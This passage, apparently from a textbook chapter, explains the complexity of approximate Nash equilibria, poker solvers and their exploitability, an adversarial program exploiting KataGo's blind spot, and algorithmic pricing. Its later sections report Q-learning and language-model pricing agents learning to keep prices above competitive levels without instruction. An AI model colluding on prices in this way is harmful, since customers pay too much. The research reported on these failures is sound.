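Many models in the earlier sections let players accept a small loss because working out the exact best strategy takes too much computing. If that is the reason, a set of strategies in which everyone's loss is small should be easier to find than an exact equilibrium. Computer scientists have found that this depends mostly on the size of the loss and the number of players.

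### What makes a problem hard

Computer scientists rate a method by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem. For a two-player game in which each player has N actions, three common kinds of growth look like this:

| N | Polynomial, such as N³ | Quasi-polynomial, such as N^(log₁₀ N) | Exponential, such as 2^N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | about 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10^9 | 10^9 | 10^301 |
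| 1,000,000 | 10^18 | 10^36 | 10^301,030 |

A problem counts as easy if some method solves every case in polynomial time. To show that a problem is probably hard, researchers prove that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for another problem that people have long failed to solve quickly.

For Nash equilibrium, that other problem is called End of the Line. It involves an enormous number of points joined by arrows, with at most one arrow leading into each point and one leading out. One point has an arrow out but none in, so it starts a line. The line can't loop back, because the start has no arrow in and every other point has at most one, so it must end somewhere. The task is to find an end, using two short programs that give the next and the previous point. If the points have 100-digit names, the line may have up to 10^100 steps, and nobody knows a general method that is much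 faster than following it.

Problems that can be translated into End of the Line form a class called PPAD. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Chen, Deng and Teng, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in this class, even with two players (recounted in Li and Li, 2026, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*). Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, just as the line is guaranteed to end, but knowing that they exist doesn't help much in finding them.

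This is strong evidence that no fast method exists, but not a proof, since nobody has proved that End of the Line itself is hard. The problem stays in the same hard class even if each player may lose a tiny amount, such as up to a thousandth when payoffs run from 0 to 1 and each player has 1,000 actions.

### Three best responses and a loss of one half

Allowing a large loss makes the problem very easy. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou found a method that guarantees a loss of at most 1/2 in any two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1. Row picks any action, Column picks a best response to it, and Row picks a best response to Column's action. Row then plays each of its two actions with probability 1/2, while Column keeps its action.

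Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. If Row starts with Rock, Column's best response is Paper, and Row's best response to Paper is Scissors. Row then plays Rock and Scissors with equal probability, and Column always plays Paper. The table shows what each action would score against the other player's strategy.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Actual payoff | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
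| **Row, against Paper** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Column, against half Rock, half Scissors** | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The method works in every game for the same reasons. Row plays a best response half the time and loses at most 1 the other half, so Row's average loss is at most 1/2. Column's action is a best response to Row's first action, so Column can gain from switching only when Row plays the second action, which happens half the time.

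In the exact equilibrium, both players choose each action with probability 1/3. Column's strategy here is as far from that as any strategy in this game can be, since two thirds of its probability would have to move to match it. Two players who always play Rock also meet the guarantee, because each earns 1/2 and could earn 1 by switching actions.

A low average loss can also include a serious mistake. Row plays Rock half the time although Rock always loses to Paper, so Row's loss is 1, the largest possible, whenever it plays Rock. A stricter definition, the well-supported approximate equilibrium, requires every action a player uses to be within the tolerance of the best one. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*, by Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, achieved 1/2 under this definition. For more than a decade before that, the best general guarantee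 had been about 2/3.

The simple method suits a player with little time because it reads few payoffs, only 2,000 of the two million when each player has 1,000 actions. In *Finding Approximate Nash Equilibria of Bimatrix Games via Payoff Queries*, Fearnley and Savani (2013) proved that any method that guarantees an error below 1/2 without randomness must read a number of payoffs that grows with the square of the number of actions, even when one player's gain is always the other's loss. A method that samples the table at random can guarantee an error of about 0.382 with far fewer payoffs, roughly in proportion to the number of actions times its logarithm.

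### From one half to 0.309

Researchers then lowered the guarantee to 0.382 and 0.364. Tsaknakis and Spirakis (2007), in *An Optimization Approach for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, reached 0.3393, which remained the best result for fifteen years. *On Tightness of Tsaknakis-Spirakis Descent Methods for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2021) showed that a better analysis of the same method couldn't lower this figure, because the method does that badly in some games. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/3-Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis, 2022) refined the method to reach 1/3. In October 2026 Li and Li reached about 0.30954. The guarantees from 0.3393 onwards hold up to an extra error that can be made as small as one likes with more computing.

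Tsaknakis and Spirakis's method starts from any pair of strategies and repeatedly shifts both slightly in whatever direction lowers the larger of the two players' losses, until no small shift helps. The result can still be poor, because a larger change might help. But the calculation showing that no small shift helps also produces a second strategy for each player, and mixing the two pairs in the right proportions gives a smaller loss.

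Li and Li keep the descent and add more candidates at the end. They fix one player's second strategy and choose the opponent's strategy to minimize the larger of the two players' losses. This gives the first player another strategy, from which they repeat the step. Doing this for both players gives four candidates, and the best mixture of the original pairs gives a fifth. Li and Li proved that at least one of the five always has a loss of no more than about 0.30954. They used OpenAI's Codex, an AI coding agent, to propose the algorithm and develop the proof. Davit Gondauri later lowered the figure to 0.30919, as Tang, Ding and Fang (2026) note in *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier*.

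The best guarantee has fallen by about 0.03 since 2007, but it is still too large to tell us much about behaviour. Suppose each firm in the quantity game can produce from 0 to 60 units. Profits then range from 0 to 3,600, so a loss of 0.309 on the scale from 0 to 1 is a loss of more than 1,100. If both firms produce 60 units, the price is zero and each forgoes a profit of 900, so this outcome counts as an approximate equilibrium at that tolerance. By comparison, the tolerance of 1% of profit used for the cartel was 16.

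The guarantees describe the worst game a method could be given, so they don't imply that the quantity game is hard. A few lines of algebra solve it.

### The price of a small loss

For a small fixed loss ε, a known method finds an approximate equilibrium in more than polynomial but much less than exponential time. Lipton, Markakis and Mehta showed that every two-player game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only a few actions. Suppose we knew an exact equilibrium and drew a sample of actions from each player's strategy. If the sample is large enough, each action earns almost as much against the sample as against the full strategy, so players who choose at random from their samples are close to equilibrium. The required sample size grows only as the logarithm of the number of actions divided by ε².

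We don't know the equilibrium, but we can try every pair of short lists and check the losses. This takes about

N^(log N / ε²)

steps, which is quasi-polynomial when ε is fixed. It is still far too slow in practice. With 1,000 actions and a tolerance of 0.25, and leaving out a constant factor that makes things worse, each list has about 110 entries and each player has more than 10^150 possible lists.

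Aviad Rubinstein proved in 2016 that no method can do much better when the allowed loss is small enough, assuming that End of the Line takes close to exponential time (an assumption called ETH for PPAD). *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) extended the result to losses that shrink as the game grows. Halving the allowed loss makes the exponent in the formula four times as large, and Golowich showed that this is essentially unavoidable. Rubinstein's theorem applies to some small loss that it doesn't specify, so it is still unknown whether a fast method can guarantee a loss of 0.2 or 0.1.

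The assumption takes its name from the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, requires exponential time. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis with new algorithms, as *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) describes. These are only slightly faster than exponential. Rubinstein's lower bound still holds for now, because the assumption about End of the Line already allows for savings of that size, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

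Golowich's lower bound also relied on the PCP for PPAD conjecture, roughly that certain large equilibrium problems stay hard even if the solution is allowed to fail for a small share of the players. Deng and colleagues report that OpenAI proved this conjecture in 2026, so the lower bound now depends only on the assumption about End of the Line.

### More players

The half-approximation extends to larger games. To add a player to a game we can already solve approximately, we fix one of the new player's actions, solve the game among the others, and find the new player's best response to the result. The new player then mixes the two actions. If the others had a loss of at most α, the right mixture gives everyone a loss of at most

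1/(2 − α).

A single player can best-respond exactly, so α starts at 0. Adding a second player raises it to 1/2, as in rock-paper-scissors, a third raises it to 2/3, and a fourth to 3/4, so m players get 1 − 1/m. A later method guarantees 1/2 for three players, but extending it to ten players still gives only 8/9.

For large numbers of players, Tang and colleagues improved the guaranteed loss from 1 − 1/m to almost 1 − 1.587/m by adjusting everyone's strategies repeatedly instead of adding players one by one. That guarantee still approaches 1 as the number of players grows, and any strategies at all keep the loss within 1. Deng and colleagues proved that, if End of the Line is as hard as Rubinstein assumed, then for any fixed loss below 1 there is a number of players at which no polynomial-time method can guarantee that loss. For a loss of 0.99 that number must be above 100, since the simple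 method already guarantees 0.99 with 100 players.

In some games, players who choose at random match the best possible guarantee. Suppose many players each have two actions, and each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. If everyone tosses a coin, each player chooses the better action half the time and so loses at most 1/2 on average. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that guaranteeing any fixed loss below 1/2 in such games is as hard as End of the Line.

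Each player in these games can easily find a best response by comparing two numbers, but it is hard to find choices for all the players that are good responses to one another. A theory that attributes approximate play to the difficulty of each player's own calculation therefore doesn't explain why this joint problem is hard.

### Avoiding the worst action

Relaxing the requirement on each player in another way doesn't make an equilibrium easier to find either. Ahunbay and colleagues considered the weakest useful form of satisficing equilibrium, in which each player uses a pure strategy and only has to avoid their worst action. A full payoff table for 100 players with ten actions each would contain 10^102 numbers, so they assumed that a short program computes the payoffs on request.

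Deciding whether such a game has a combination in which nobody plays their worst action is NP-complete, as is deciding whether it has a pure Nash equilibrium. A fast method for either would therefore give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Counting the combinations is just as hard as counting pure equilibria. This is expected with two actions, because avoiding the worse action means choosing the better one, but Ahunbay and colleagues proved it for any fixed number of actions.

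They also proved that in potential games, such as commuters' choice of routes, a stable combination is no easier to find when each player is content with any option but the worst. Commuters who keep switching to better routes will eventually settle, but in the worst case this takes an exponential number of changes.

The problem does become easier if some players may do badly. Suppose we want a share α of the players to choose among the top share β of their actions. Ahunbay and colleagues found a fast randomised method for every case in which α is at most β, and proved that the problem is NP-hard whenever α is larger. With ten actions each:

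| What the players must do | Easy for | Hard for |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the worst action | up to 90% of players | more than 90% |
| Choose one of the best five | up to 50% | more than 50% |
| Choose the best action | up to 10% | more than 10% |

The approximate equilibria that are easy to find are those that random play already achieves. If everyone picks one of ten actions at random, each player has a 90% chance of avoiding the worst action and a 10% chance of choosing the best. As with the coin tosses, guaranteeing anything better than random play is hard.

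Some games with many actions, where each player's payoff depends only on their neighbours, are an exception. They always have a combination of actions in which nobody plays their worst action, and a computer can find it quickly, although finding a pure Nash equilibrium remains hard.

### Is an equilibrium that no computer can find a bad prediction?

Some economists argue that a theory shouldn't predict outcomes that would require solving an intractable problem. Ahunbay and colleagues trace this view to Gilboa and Zemel (1989) and Camara (2022). They conclude that any theory in which no player ever chooses their worst action violates this principle.

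If no fast method exists for finding an approximate equilibrium, no process of learning or competition that a computer could simulate quickly will reach one quickly in every game. If players with modest computing power could reach one within a reasonable number of rounds in every game, one computer could simulate them all and would have a fast method. Defenders of equilibrium therefore can't avoid the problem by replying that nobody has to compute it because players may reach it by trial and error or competition may push them there. Such a process could still work quickly in particular games, or work eventually.

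The argument therefore depends on whether the hard games resemble real ones. Researchers build the hard games by translating End of the Line or a logic puzzle into payoffs, and there is no particular reason to expect a market to resemble the result. Randomly drawn games are often easy to solve. About 63% of large two-player ones have a pure Nash equilibrium, which a computer can find by checking every cell of the payoff table. But real games aren't random either, so this is only weak evidence that they are easy.

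Some games have structure that can make an approximate equilibrium easier to find. A computer can solve any two-player zero-sum game exactly in polynomial time. *Games of fixed rank*, by Kannan and Theobald, extends part of this result to games that are nearly zero-sum in the sense that they have low rank. A game's rank is defined using the table that gives the sum of the two players' payoffs for each pair of actions. The rank is the smallest number of products needed to write this table as a sum, where each product multiplies a number that depends only on Row's action by one that depends only on Column's. A zero-sum game has rank 0 because every entry in the table is zero. For any fixed rank and any fixed tolerance, their method finds an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time.

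The two-firm game has this structure. The firms' joint profit is

(q1 + q2) × (120 − q1 − q2) = (120q1 − q1²) + (120q2 − q2²) − 2 × q1 × q2,

which is a sum of three such products, so the game has rank 3 however finely the firms can vary their output. Economists tend to choose models with simple formulas like this one, so the games they study are probably easier than the worst case. This reply has to be made game by game, though. Potential games have a good deal of structure too, and it guarantees an equilibrium without making it quick to find.

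A different reply is to predict a weaker kind of equilibrium. Suppose a player can see after each round what every action would have earned, and gradually shifts towards those that have done well. With payoffs between 0 and 1, simple rules of this kind guarantee that after T rounds the player's average payoff is at most

√(ln N / 2T)

below that of the best single action, whatever the other players do. With 1,000 actions, about 1,400 rounds are enough to get within 0.05. If everyone learns this way, the record of their play approaches what game theorists call a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which nobody would have done better by playing one fixed action throughout.

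This takes little computing even with many players, so it passes the plausibility test. But it permits strange behaviour. Suppose two people playing rock-paper-scissors always choose the same action as each other, cycling through Rock, Paper and Scissors. They tie every round and earn 1/2 each. Either player would also have averaged 1/2 by sticking to one action, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet either player could have won every round by choosing differently, and anyone who noticed the pattern would do so.

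Learning rules can also leave players open to exploitation. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (2026) studies whether two players can learn in a way that stops a third, who plans around their learning, from earning more than a coarse correlated equilibrium allows. Rules that did this quickly in every three-player game would also find approximate Nash equilibria in every two-player game, to within tolerances far below 0.309. So if Nash equilibrium is as hard to compute as it seems, no rules can do this quickly in every three-player game.

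An equilibrium can also be easy to compute but predict play poorly. The 11–20 game has only 100 possible pairs of requests, so a computer finds its mixed equilibrium at once, but the students' requests were far from it.

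## What happens when players solve a simplified version of the game

A player who can't solve a game can solve a smaller one that resembles it, as Simon's factory managers did when they treated every cost as quadratic. Their customers placed orders without trying to outwit the factory, but players in a game respond to one another, and the others may have simplified the game differently or not at all. An exact solution of the smaller game can therefore do badly in the real one, and players who simplify the game may have no equilibrium to reach.

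### Equilibrium among players with limited strategies

In *Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents*, Bowling and Veloso (2004) describe a limitation as a restriction that leaves a player only some of the strategies the rules allow. For example, a robot that can't tell two positions apart has to act the same way in both. In a restricted equilibrium, each player uses the best of their permitted strategies against the other players' strategies.

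Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, one player has to choose Paper exactly half the time. That player can no longer play the ordinary equilibrium strategy. The limited player does best to choose Rock a third of the time and Scissors a sixth, and the opponent plays Paper a third of the time and Scissors two thirds. The opponent earns 1/6 a round on average instead of zero. In Bowling and Veloso's simulations, two learning programs settled on this outcome, although the unrestricted one had no information about the other's limitation.

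Restricting a player's options never helps that player in a zero-sum game, but it can in other games. If one firm in the quantity game can only run its factory at 60 units, its rival's best response is to produce 30. The price is then 30 and the restricted firm earns 1,800, compared with 1,600 in the ordinary equilibrium.

Restricted equilibria don't always exist. If both players in rock-paper-scissors can use only pure strategies, one of them always wants to switch. In a single-step game, an equilibrium does exist if each player's permitted strategies form a convex set, meaning any mixture of two permitted strategies is also permitted.

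Convexity is not enough when a game passes through several situations. In Bowling and Veloso's counterexample, each player must use the same probabilities in every situation. For example, in a game of hide-and-seek, the hider picks the left or right room, then the left or right cupboard inside it. The left room's right cupboard and the right room's left cupboard have glass doors, so the seeker always finds a hider there. Otherwise, the seeker has time to check only one room.

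A hider with a good memory would toss a coin to choose the room and then pick the safe cupboard, and the seeker would find them half the time. Now suppose the hider forgets which room they are in and must choose left with the same probability both times. If they toss a coin at each step, they end up behind glass half the time, and a seeker who picks a room at random finds them 75% of the time. Always going left, or always going right, reduces this to 50%. The hider therefore always does best by sticking to one side, but the seeker's best reply is to search that side, and the hider then wants to switch, so no pair of strategies is stable.

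An equilibrium still exists if players can set their probabilities separately in each situation, the set of permitted mixtures in each situation is convex, and players discount future payoffs. One also exists under any convex restriction if nobody's actions affect which situation comes next. Bowling and Veloso's example is a set of instruments on a space probe that follows a fixed course. If all the players share the same payoff, an equilibrium exists under practically any restriction, because the permitted combination of strategies that is best for the team is an equilibrium. Bowling and Veloso warn that most of the simplifications that make large problems manageable don't let players set their probabilities separately in each situation, since they work by treating many situations alike.

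### Solving a smaller game of poker

Computer poker is the most thoroughly measured case of players who solve a simplified game. Much of the work concerns heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player version of Texas hold'em in which the rules fix the size and number of bets. It has about 3 × 10^14 decision points.

Programmers first shrink the game by sorting hands into groups of similar strength and requiring the program to play every hand in a group the same way. In versions of poker with free bet sizes, they also allow only a few sizes, such as half the pot, the whole pot or all the player's chips. Černý, Bošanský and An (2020) note in *Finite State Machines Play Extensive-Form Games* that even deciding whether a simplification with a given error exists is NP-complete in general. They instead limit players to small finite state machines in the original game.

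Two copies of the program then play the small game against each other many times. At each decision, the program calculates its regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the program's current mix, and adds it to a running total for that action. Suppose the program starts by folding, calling and raising a third of the time each, when folding would earn −1, calling 2 and raising 1. The mix earns 2/3, so the regrets are −5/3 for folding, 4/3 for calling and 1/3 for raising. Next time, the program ignores the negative regret and chooses the other actions in proportion to theirs, calling 80% of the time and raising 20%.

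This works because the game is zero-sum and has two players. Suppose the first copy has earned v per round on average, so the second has earned −v, and neither could have earned more than ε extra per round by playing a fixed strategy. Then no strategy can earn more than v + ε against the second copy's average strategy. The first copy's average strategy must earn at least v − ε against any strategy, since otherwise the second copy's regret would exceed ε. If both play their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching.

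The program then has to use its strategy in the real game. If an opponent bets five chips into a pot of four, and the small game has no such bet, the program may treat it as a bet of four. Opponents can exploit this by making bets that the small game lacks, because the program acts on the wrong pot size.

The last step is to measure the strategy's exploitability, which is how much less it earns than an equilibrium strategy when the opponent responds perfectly. For years nobody could do this for limit hold'em, because checking every state of the game would have taken ten years at three billion states a second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reorganised the calculation so that 72 processors could finish it in about a day.

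Researchers measured exploitability in milliblinds per hand. A milliblind is a thousandth of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 milliblinds per hand, and professionals aim to win at least 50 from weaker players. Seven entries in a 2010 computer poker competition had exploitabilities from 135 to 422. The top-ranked program had an exploitability of 300 but beat the least exploitable program by about 3 milliblinds per hand, so being harder to exploit did not guarantee winning.

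### Why limit hold'em counts as solved

In *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2015) announced Cepheus, a program with an exploitability of 0.986 milliblinds per hand. They achieved this by working on the full game instead of a simplified version. Cepheus treats two hands as the same only when they differ by a swap of suits, which makes no difference to the game. Merging those hands still left about 10^13 decision points, and the calculation took 68 days on 200 computers.

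They called the game "essentially" solved because a lifetime of play couldn't tell this strategy from an exact one. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so the average over that many hands has a standard deviation of

5/√61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds.

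The one-sided 95% confidence margin is 1.64 standard errors, or about 1 milliblind a hand. A perfect opponent who won 0.986 milliblinds a hand on average would have about a 1 in 20 chance of being behind after 70 years. The randomness of the game and the length of a human life give a principled value for the tolerance ε, which is arbitrary in most uses of epsilon-equilibrium.

In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, an extended version of the paper, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) also played Cepheus against earlier programs from their university, all of which had solved simplified games. The figures are in milliblinds per hand.

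| Program | Loss to a perfect opponent | Average loss to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8 |
| Cepheus | 1 | 0 |

Cepheus plays almost perfectly, but it doesn't look for its opponents' mistakes, so it wins little from programs that would lose heavily to a perfect opponent, one that exploits every mistake. The 2009 program solved a more detailed simplified game in separate pieces, a shortcut with no theoretical guarantee. It did better than its predecessor in matches but much worse against a perfect opponent.

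### When a more detailed simplification is worse

A program that solves a more detailed version of the game can become more exploitable. *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games* (Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2009) showed this in Leduc hold'em, a game with only six cards (two Kings, two Queens and two Jacks) that a computer can solve exactly. When neither player in the simplified game could tell Jacks from Queens at the start, the resulting strategy had an exploitability of 272 thousandths of a bet per hand. When both players could tell all three cards apart, exploitability rose to 360.

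Waugh and colleagues explain this with a zero-sum game in which Column pays Row the amount shown:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| **B** | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If Row plays B with probability x, Row earns 7 against a, 2 + 8x against b, 8 − 3x against c and 6x against d. Row can guarantee at most 5.33, by playing B with probability 8/9, which makes the payoffs against c and d equal.

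Suppose a simplification leaves out c and d. Row can then guarantee 7 with any x of at least 5/8, so the small game has many solutions. The full game's solution is among them, and even the worst of them guarantees 3.75 in the full game. Now suppose the simplification includes c. Column can use c against B, so Row shifts towards A until b and c give Row the same payoff, at x = 6/11. In the full game, Column replies with d, and Row gets only 3.27. Adding c leaves Row worse off than any solution of the smaller game would, because the simplification now includes an action that punishes B but still omits d, which punishes A.

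Adding options for Row to the simplified game can also make Row do worse in the full game. If Row can play only B and Column only c, Row earns 5, and B never earns less than that in the full game. If Row can also play A, A is the better choice in the small game because it earns 8 against c. But Column can play d in the full game, and A earns nothing against d.

Waugh and colleagues proved that adding detail to a player's side of the simplified game can't make the resulting strategy more exploitable if the opponent's strategies are left complete. The player then picks the permitted strategy with the best guarantee in the real game, and having more strategies to choose from can't lower that guarantee. In Leduc hold'em against a complete opponent, exploitability fell from 219 when the program didn't distinguish its private cards at first, to 69 when it could recognise Kings, and to 55 when it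 could tell all three ranks apart.

Modeling an opponent who plays the full version of a large game seemed to need too much memory. Johanson, Bard and colleagues (2012), in *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games*, avoided storing most of that opponent's strategy. They computed its best responses for one part of the game at a time and then discarded them. With the same simplification that Hyperborean used in 2011, this cut exploitability from 104 to 41 milliblinds. But in tests with two smaller simplifications, the less exploitable strategies lost 17 to 26 milliblinds a hand to strategies that the ordinary method produced from the same simplification.

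It isn't clear how often extra detail hurts in practice. In their 2011 study, Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping hands in limit hold'em, and exploitability fell with all four as the simplified game grew larger. Solving a given simplified game more precisely lowered exploitability less reliably, and could even raise it. In one case in the 2012 paper, exploitability in the real game fell to 277 milliblinds early in the calculation and then rose to 305, even as the strategy came closer to equilibrium in the simplified game.

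### Three or more players

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who uses any equilibrium strategy can't do worse than the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. But in a game with more than two players, a player can lose even with an exact equilibrium strategy, as Facebook AI points out in its account of the poker program Pluribus.

Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built Pluribus, illustrate part of the problem with the Lemonade Stand game, in which players choose points on a ring and want to be as far from each other as possible. If the ring is a clock face and there are three players, standing at 12, 4 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so are 1, 5 and 9, and 2, 6 and 10. If each player solves the game alone and picks a different equilibrium, they might stand at 12, 5 and 6, which is not an equilibrium because two of them are side by side. In a two-player zero-sum game, players who each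 find an equilibrium alone still end up in one together, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

With three players, self-play also loses its guarantee, because one player's loss no longer equals a single opponent's gain and the argument about v and ε fails. Reducing regret then leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, the weaker kind that allowed two people to tie forever at rock-paper-scissors. MacQueen and Wright (2023) recover a guarantee in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* for games that nearly split into separate two-player zero-sum games and meet a stability condition. Pluribus had no such guarantee, but it beat professionals at six-player poker.

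### Go programs with a blind spot

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an exact solution could not be exploited, but the game is far too large to solve or to measure exploitability exactly. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed estimating a program's exploitability from the results of a second program trained to beat it. This estimate is a lower bound, since a better opponent might win more.

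In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained such an opponent against the Go program KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games at settings where KataGo plays better than any human, although it played Go badly. It let KataGo form a ring of stones around one of the opponent's groups and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur on the team learned the method and beat a leading program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

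KataGo had learned by playing against copies of itself. The copies had the same blind spot, so they never exploited the mistake, just as Column couldn't exploit Row's playing A when the small game had no d. KataGo's loss was tiny against the opponents it met in training, but close to the largest possible against the opponent best able to exploit it.

In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. They trained the program on positions of this kind, trained it against a series of new attackers, and replaced its neural network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring. Fixing weaknesses one at a time doesn't bring a strategy close to equilibrium if the opponent can keep searching for new ones.

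### Firms that watch only the average

Firms rarely face opponents who search for their worst mistake, so a simplified strategy may cost them much less than it would against such an opponent. Economists who model an industry over time usually assume that each firm plans for every possible combination of its rivals' sizes or technologies. If 20 firms can each be in one of 10 conditions, there are about 10 million combinations, even if we count only how many firms are in each condition.

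Gabriel Weintraub, Lanier Benkard and Benjamin Van Roy proposed a simpler model in 2008, called oblivious equilibrium. Each firm considers only its own condition and the long-run average state of the industry, and chooses the best such strategy given that the other firms do the same. The approximation is good if a single firm would gain little by tracking all its rivals while they stayed oblivious.

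A small example shows how the error behaves. Suppose each of n firms has a machine that works in half of all months, at random. The price is 120 minus total output divided by n, and making q units costs q²/2. An oblivious firm with a working machine assumes that half its rivals are working too. In equilibrium it makes 80n/(n + 1) units. If it could see how many rivals were working, it would make a little more in months with few and a little less in months with many. This would raise its average profit by a share of

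(n − 1)/(4(n + 2)²).

| Number of firms | Gain from seeing every rival |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 0.24% |
| 1,000 | 0.025% |

With many firms, the random breakdowns largely cancel out and the price hardly moves. Oblivious equilibrium is then an ε-equilibrium of the full game, with a very small ε.

This fails if one firm is large. Suppose a giant rival lowers the price by 40 in the months when it operates, which is half of them, and the other firms are tiny. In a month when its own machine works, an oblivious firm makes 66.7 units and earns 2,222 on average, but it could earn 200 more, or 9%, by watching the giant. Adding more tiny firms doesn't reduce this gain. Weintraub and colleagues proved that the error vanishes as a market grows if the industry is unlikely to contain very large firms. They also found bounds on the error that a researcher can estimate for a particular industry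 by simulation, without solving the full game.

### Programs that learn to set prices

A pricing program may simplify the game further by ignoring that its rivals also make decisions. In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated firms that set prices using Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method. Each program estimates the long-run profit from each price, given the prices in the last round. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and does so less often over time. Q-learning works for a single decision maker in a stable environment, but a rival that is also learning makes the environment unstable.

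The programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a cartel would have made over the ordinary equilibrium. In the quantity game, this would be a profit of about 1,740 to 1,780 for each firm. The programs could not communicate, and nobody had instructed them to collude. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to undercut, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to collude, since the price cuts punished undercutting and made it unprofitable.

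Others have argued that the high prices can result from unfinished learning. Suppose two programs with no memory of past rounds each choose between making 30 and 40 units. Both have made 40 for a long time, so each estimates its profit from 40 at 1,600. They then happen to try 30 in the same rounds, earn 1,800 each, and keep making 30. Either program would earn 2,000 by making 40 while its rival made 30, but its estimate for 40 is still 1,600, from when the rival was also making 40.

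Later experiments correct this estimate only slowly. If the program moves its estimate 15% of the way towards each new result, one experiment with 40 raises the estimate from 1,600 to 1,660, which is still below 1,800, so the program goes back to 30. The program would need five such experiments to change its choice. If the programs have nearly stopped experimenting by then, they keep producing the cartel's output without any threat of punishment.

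John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that pricing programs often settled on high prices when they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged. Prices came much closer to competitive levels when the programs also worked out what their other prices would have earned. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin likewise traced seemingly collusive prices to too little experimentation.

Customers pay too much under both explanations, but the high prices could last if the programs punish undercutting. If learning is merely unfinished, they should not last, because a firm that switched to a better program could profitably undercut its rival. The retaliation that Calvano and colleagues observed is evidence of punishment in their setting, but Asker and colleagues' results show that high prices alone are not evidence of punishment. In a study of German petrol stations, Stephanie Assad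 and colleagues linked the adoption of pricing software to higher margins where stations had few competitors.

### Language models in repeated games

Firms can now use language models for such decisions. These models reason in words and don't need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that pricing agents based on language models reached prices above the competitive level, and that seemingly harmless changes to the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went. Studies of other games have found that language models often depart from equilibrium and that small differences in wording change their behaviour.

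Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that under certain conditions, and without special training, such agents eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. Each agent watches its opponents and estimates how likely each of their possible strategies is. In each round it samples one of these strategies in proportion to its probability and plays a best response to it. As evidence builds up, it predicts its opponents' behaviour more accurately.

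The proof requires the agents' initial beliefs to give some weight to what their opponents actually do. It also excludes games such as rock-paper-scissors and uneven matching pennies, in which every player does worse if the others can foresee their action. Kang tested the idea on Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, by having copies of it play five repeated games against each other. Agents that only predicted the opponent's next move could settle on equilibria of a single round. Only agents that inferred the opponent's whole strategy and planned ahead sustained cooperation that depends on future rewards. Because every player was a copy of the same model, the experiments don't show how different models would fare against each other.

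Kang presents convergence to equilibrium as a form of stability, but prices can differ widely between equilibria. Patient firms with no known last round can sustain the cartel or the ordinary equilibrium, so agents that met all of Kang's conditions could settle on either.

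## Which model predicts what players do

Some theories of approximate play describe how people reach a choice, as Simon wanted, while others, such as epsilon-equilibrium, do not. Laboratory experiments can show how well each kind predicts what players do, because the experimenter sets the payoffs and can work out every theory's predictions before anyone plays.

### Payoff changes that shouldn't matter

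In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) looked for payoff changes that alter how people play but not the equilibrium prediction. Their subjects were students who played each game once, for money.

In one set of games, Row earned 80 cents at Top-Left or Bottom-Right and 40 cents otherwise, while Column earned 40 cents when Row earned 80 and 80 cents when Row earned 40. Goeree and Holt then changed only Row's prize at Top-Left. Column's payoffs stayed the same, so in equilibrium Row should play Top half the time in every version. Each version had 25 people in each role.

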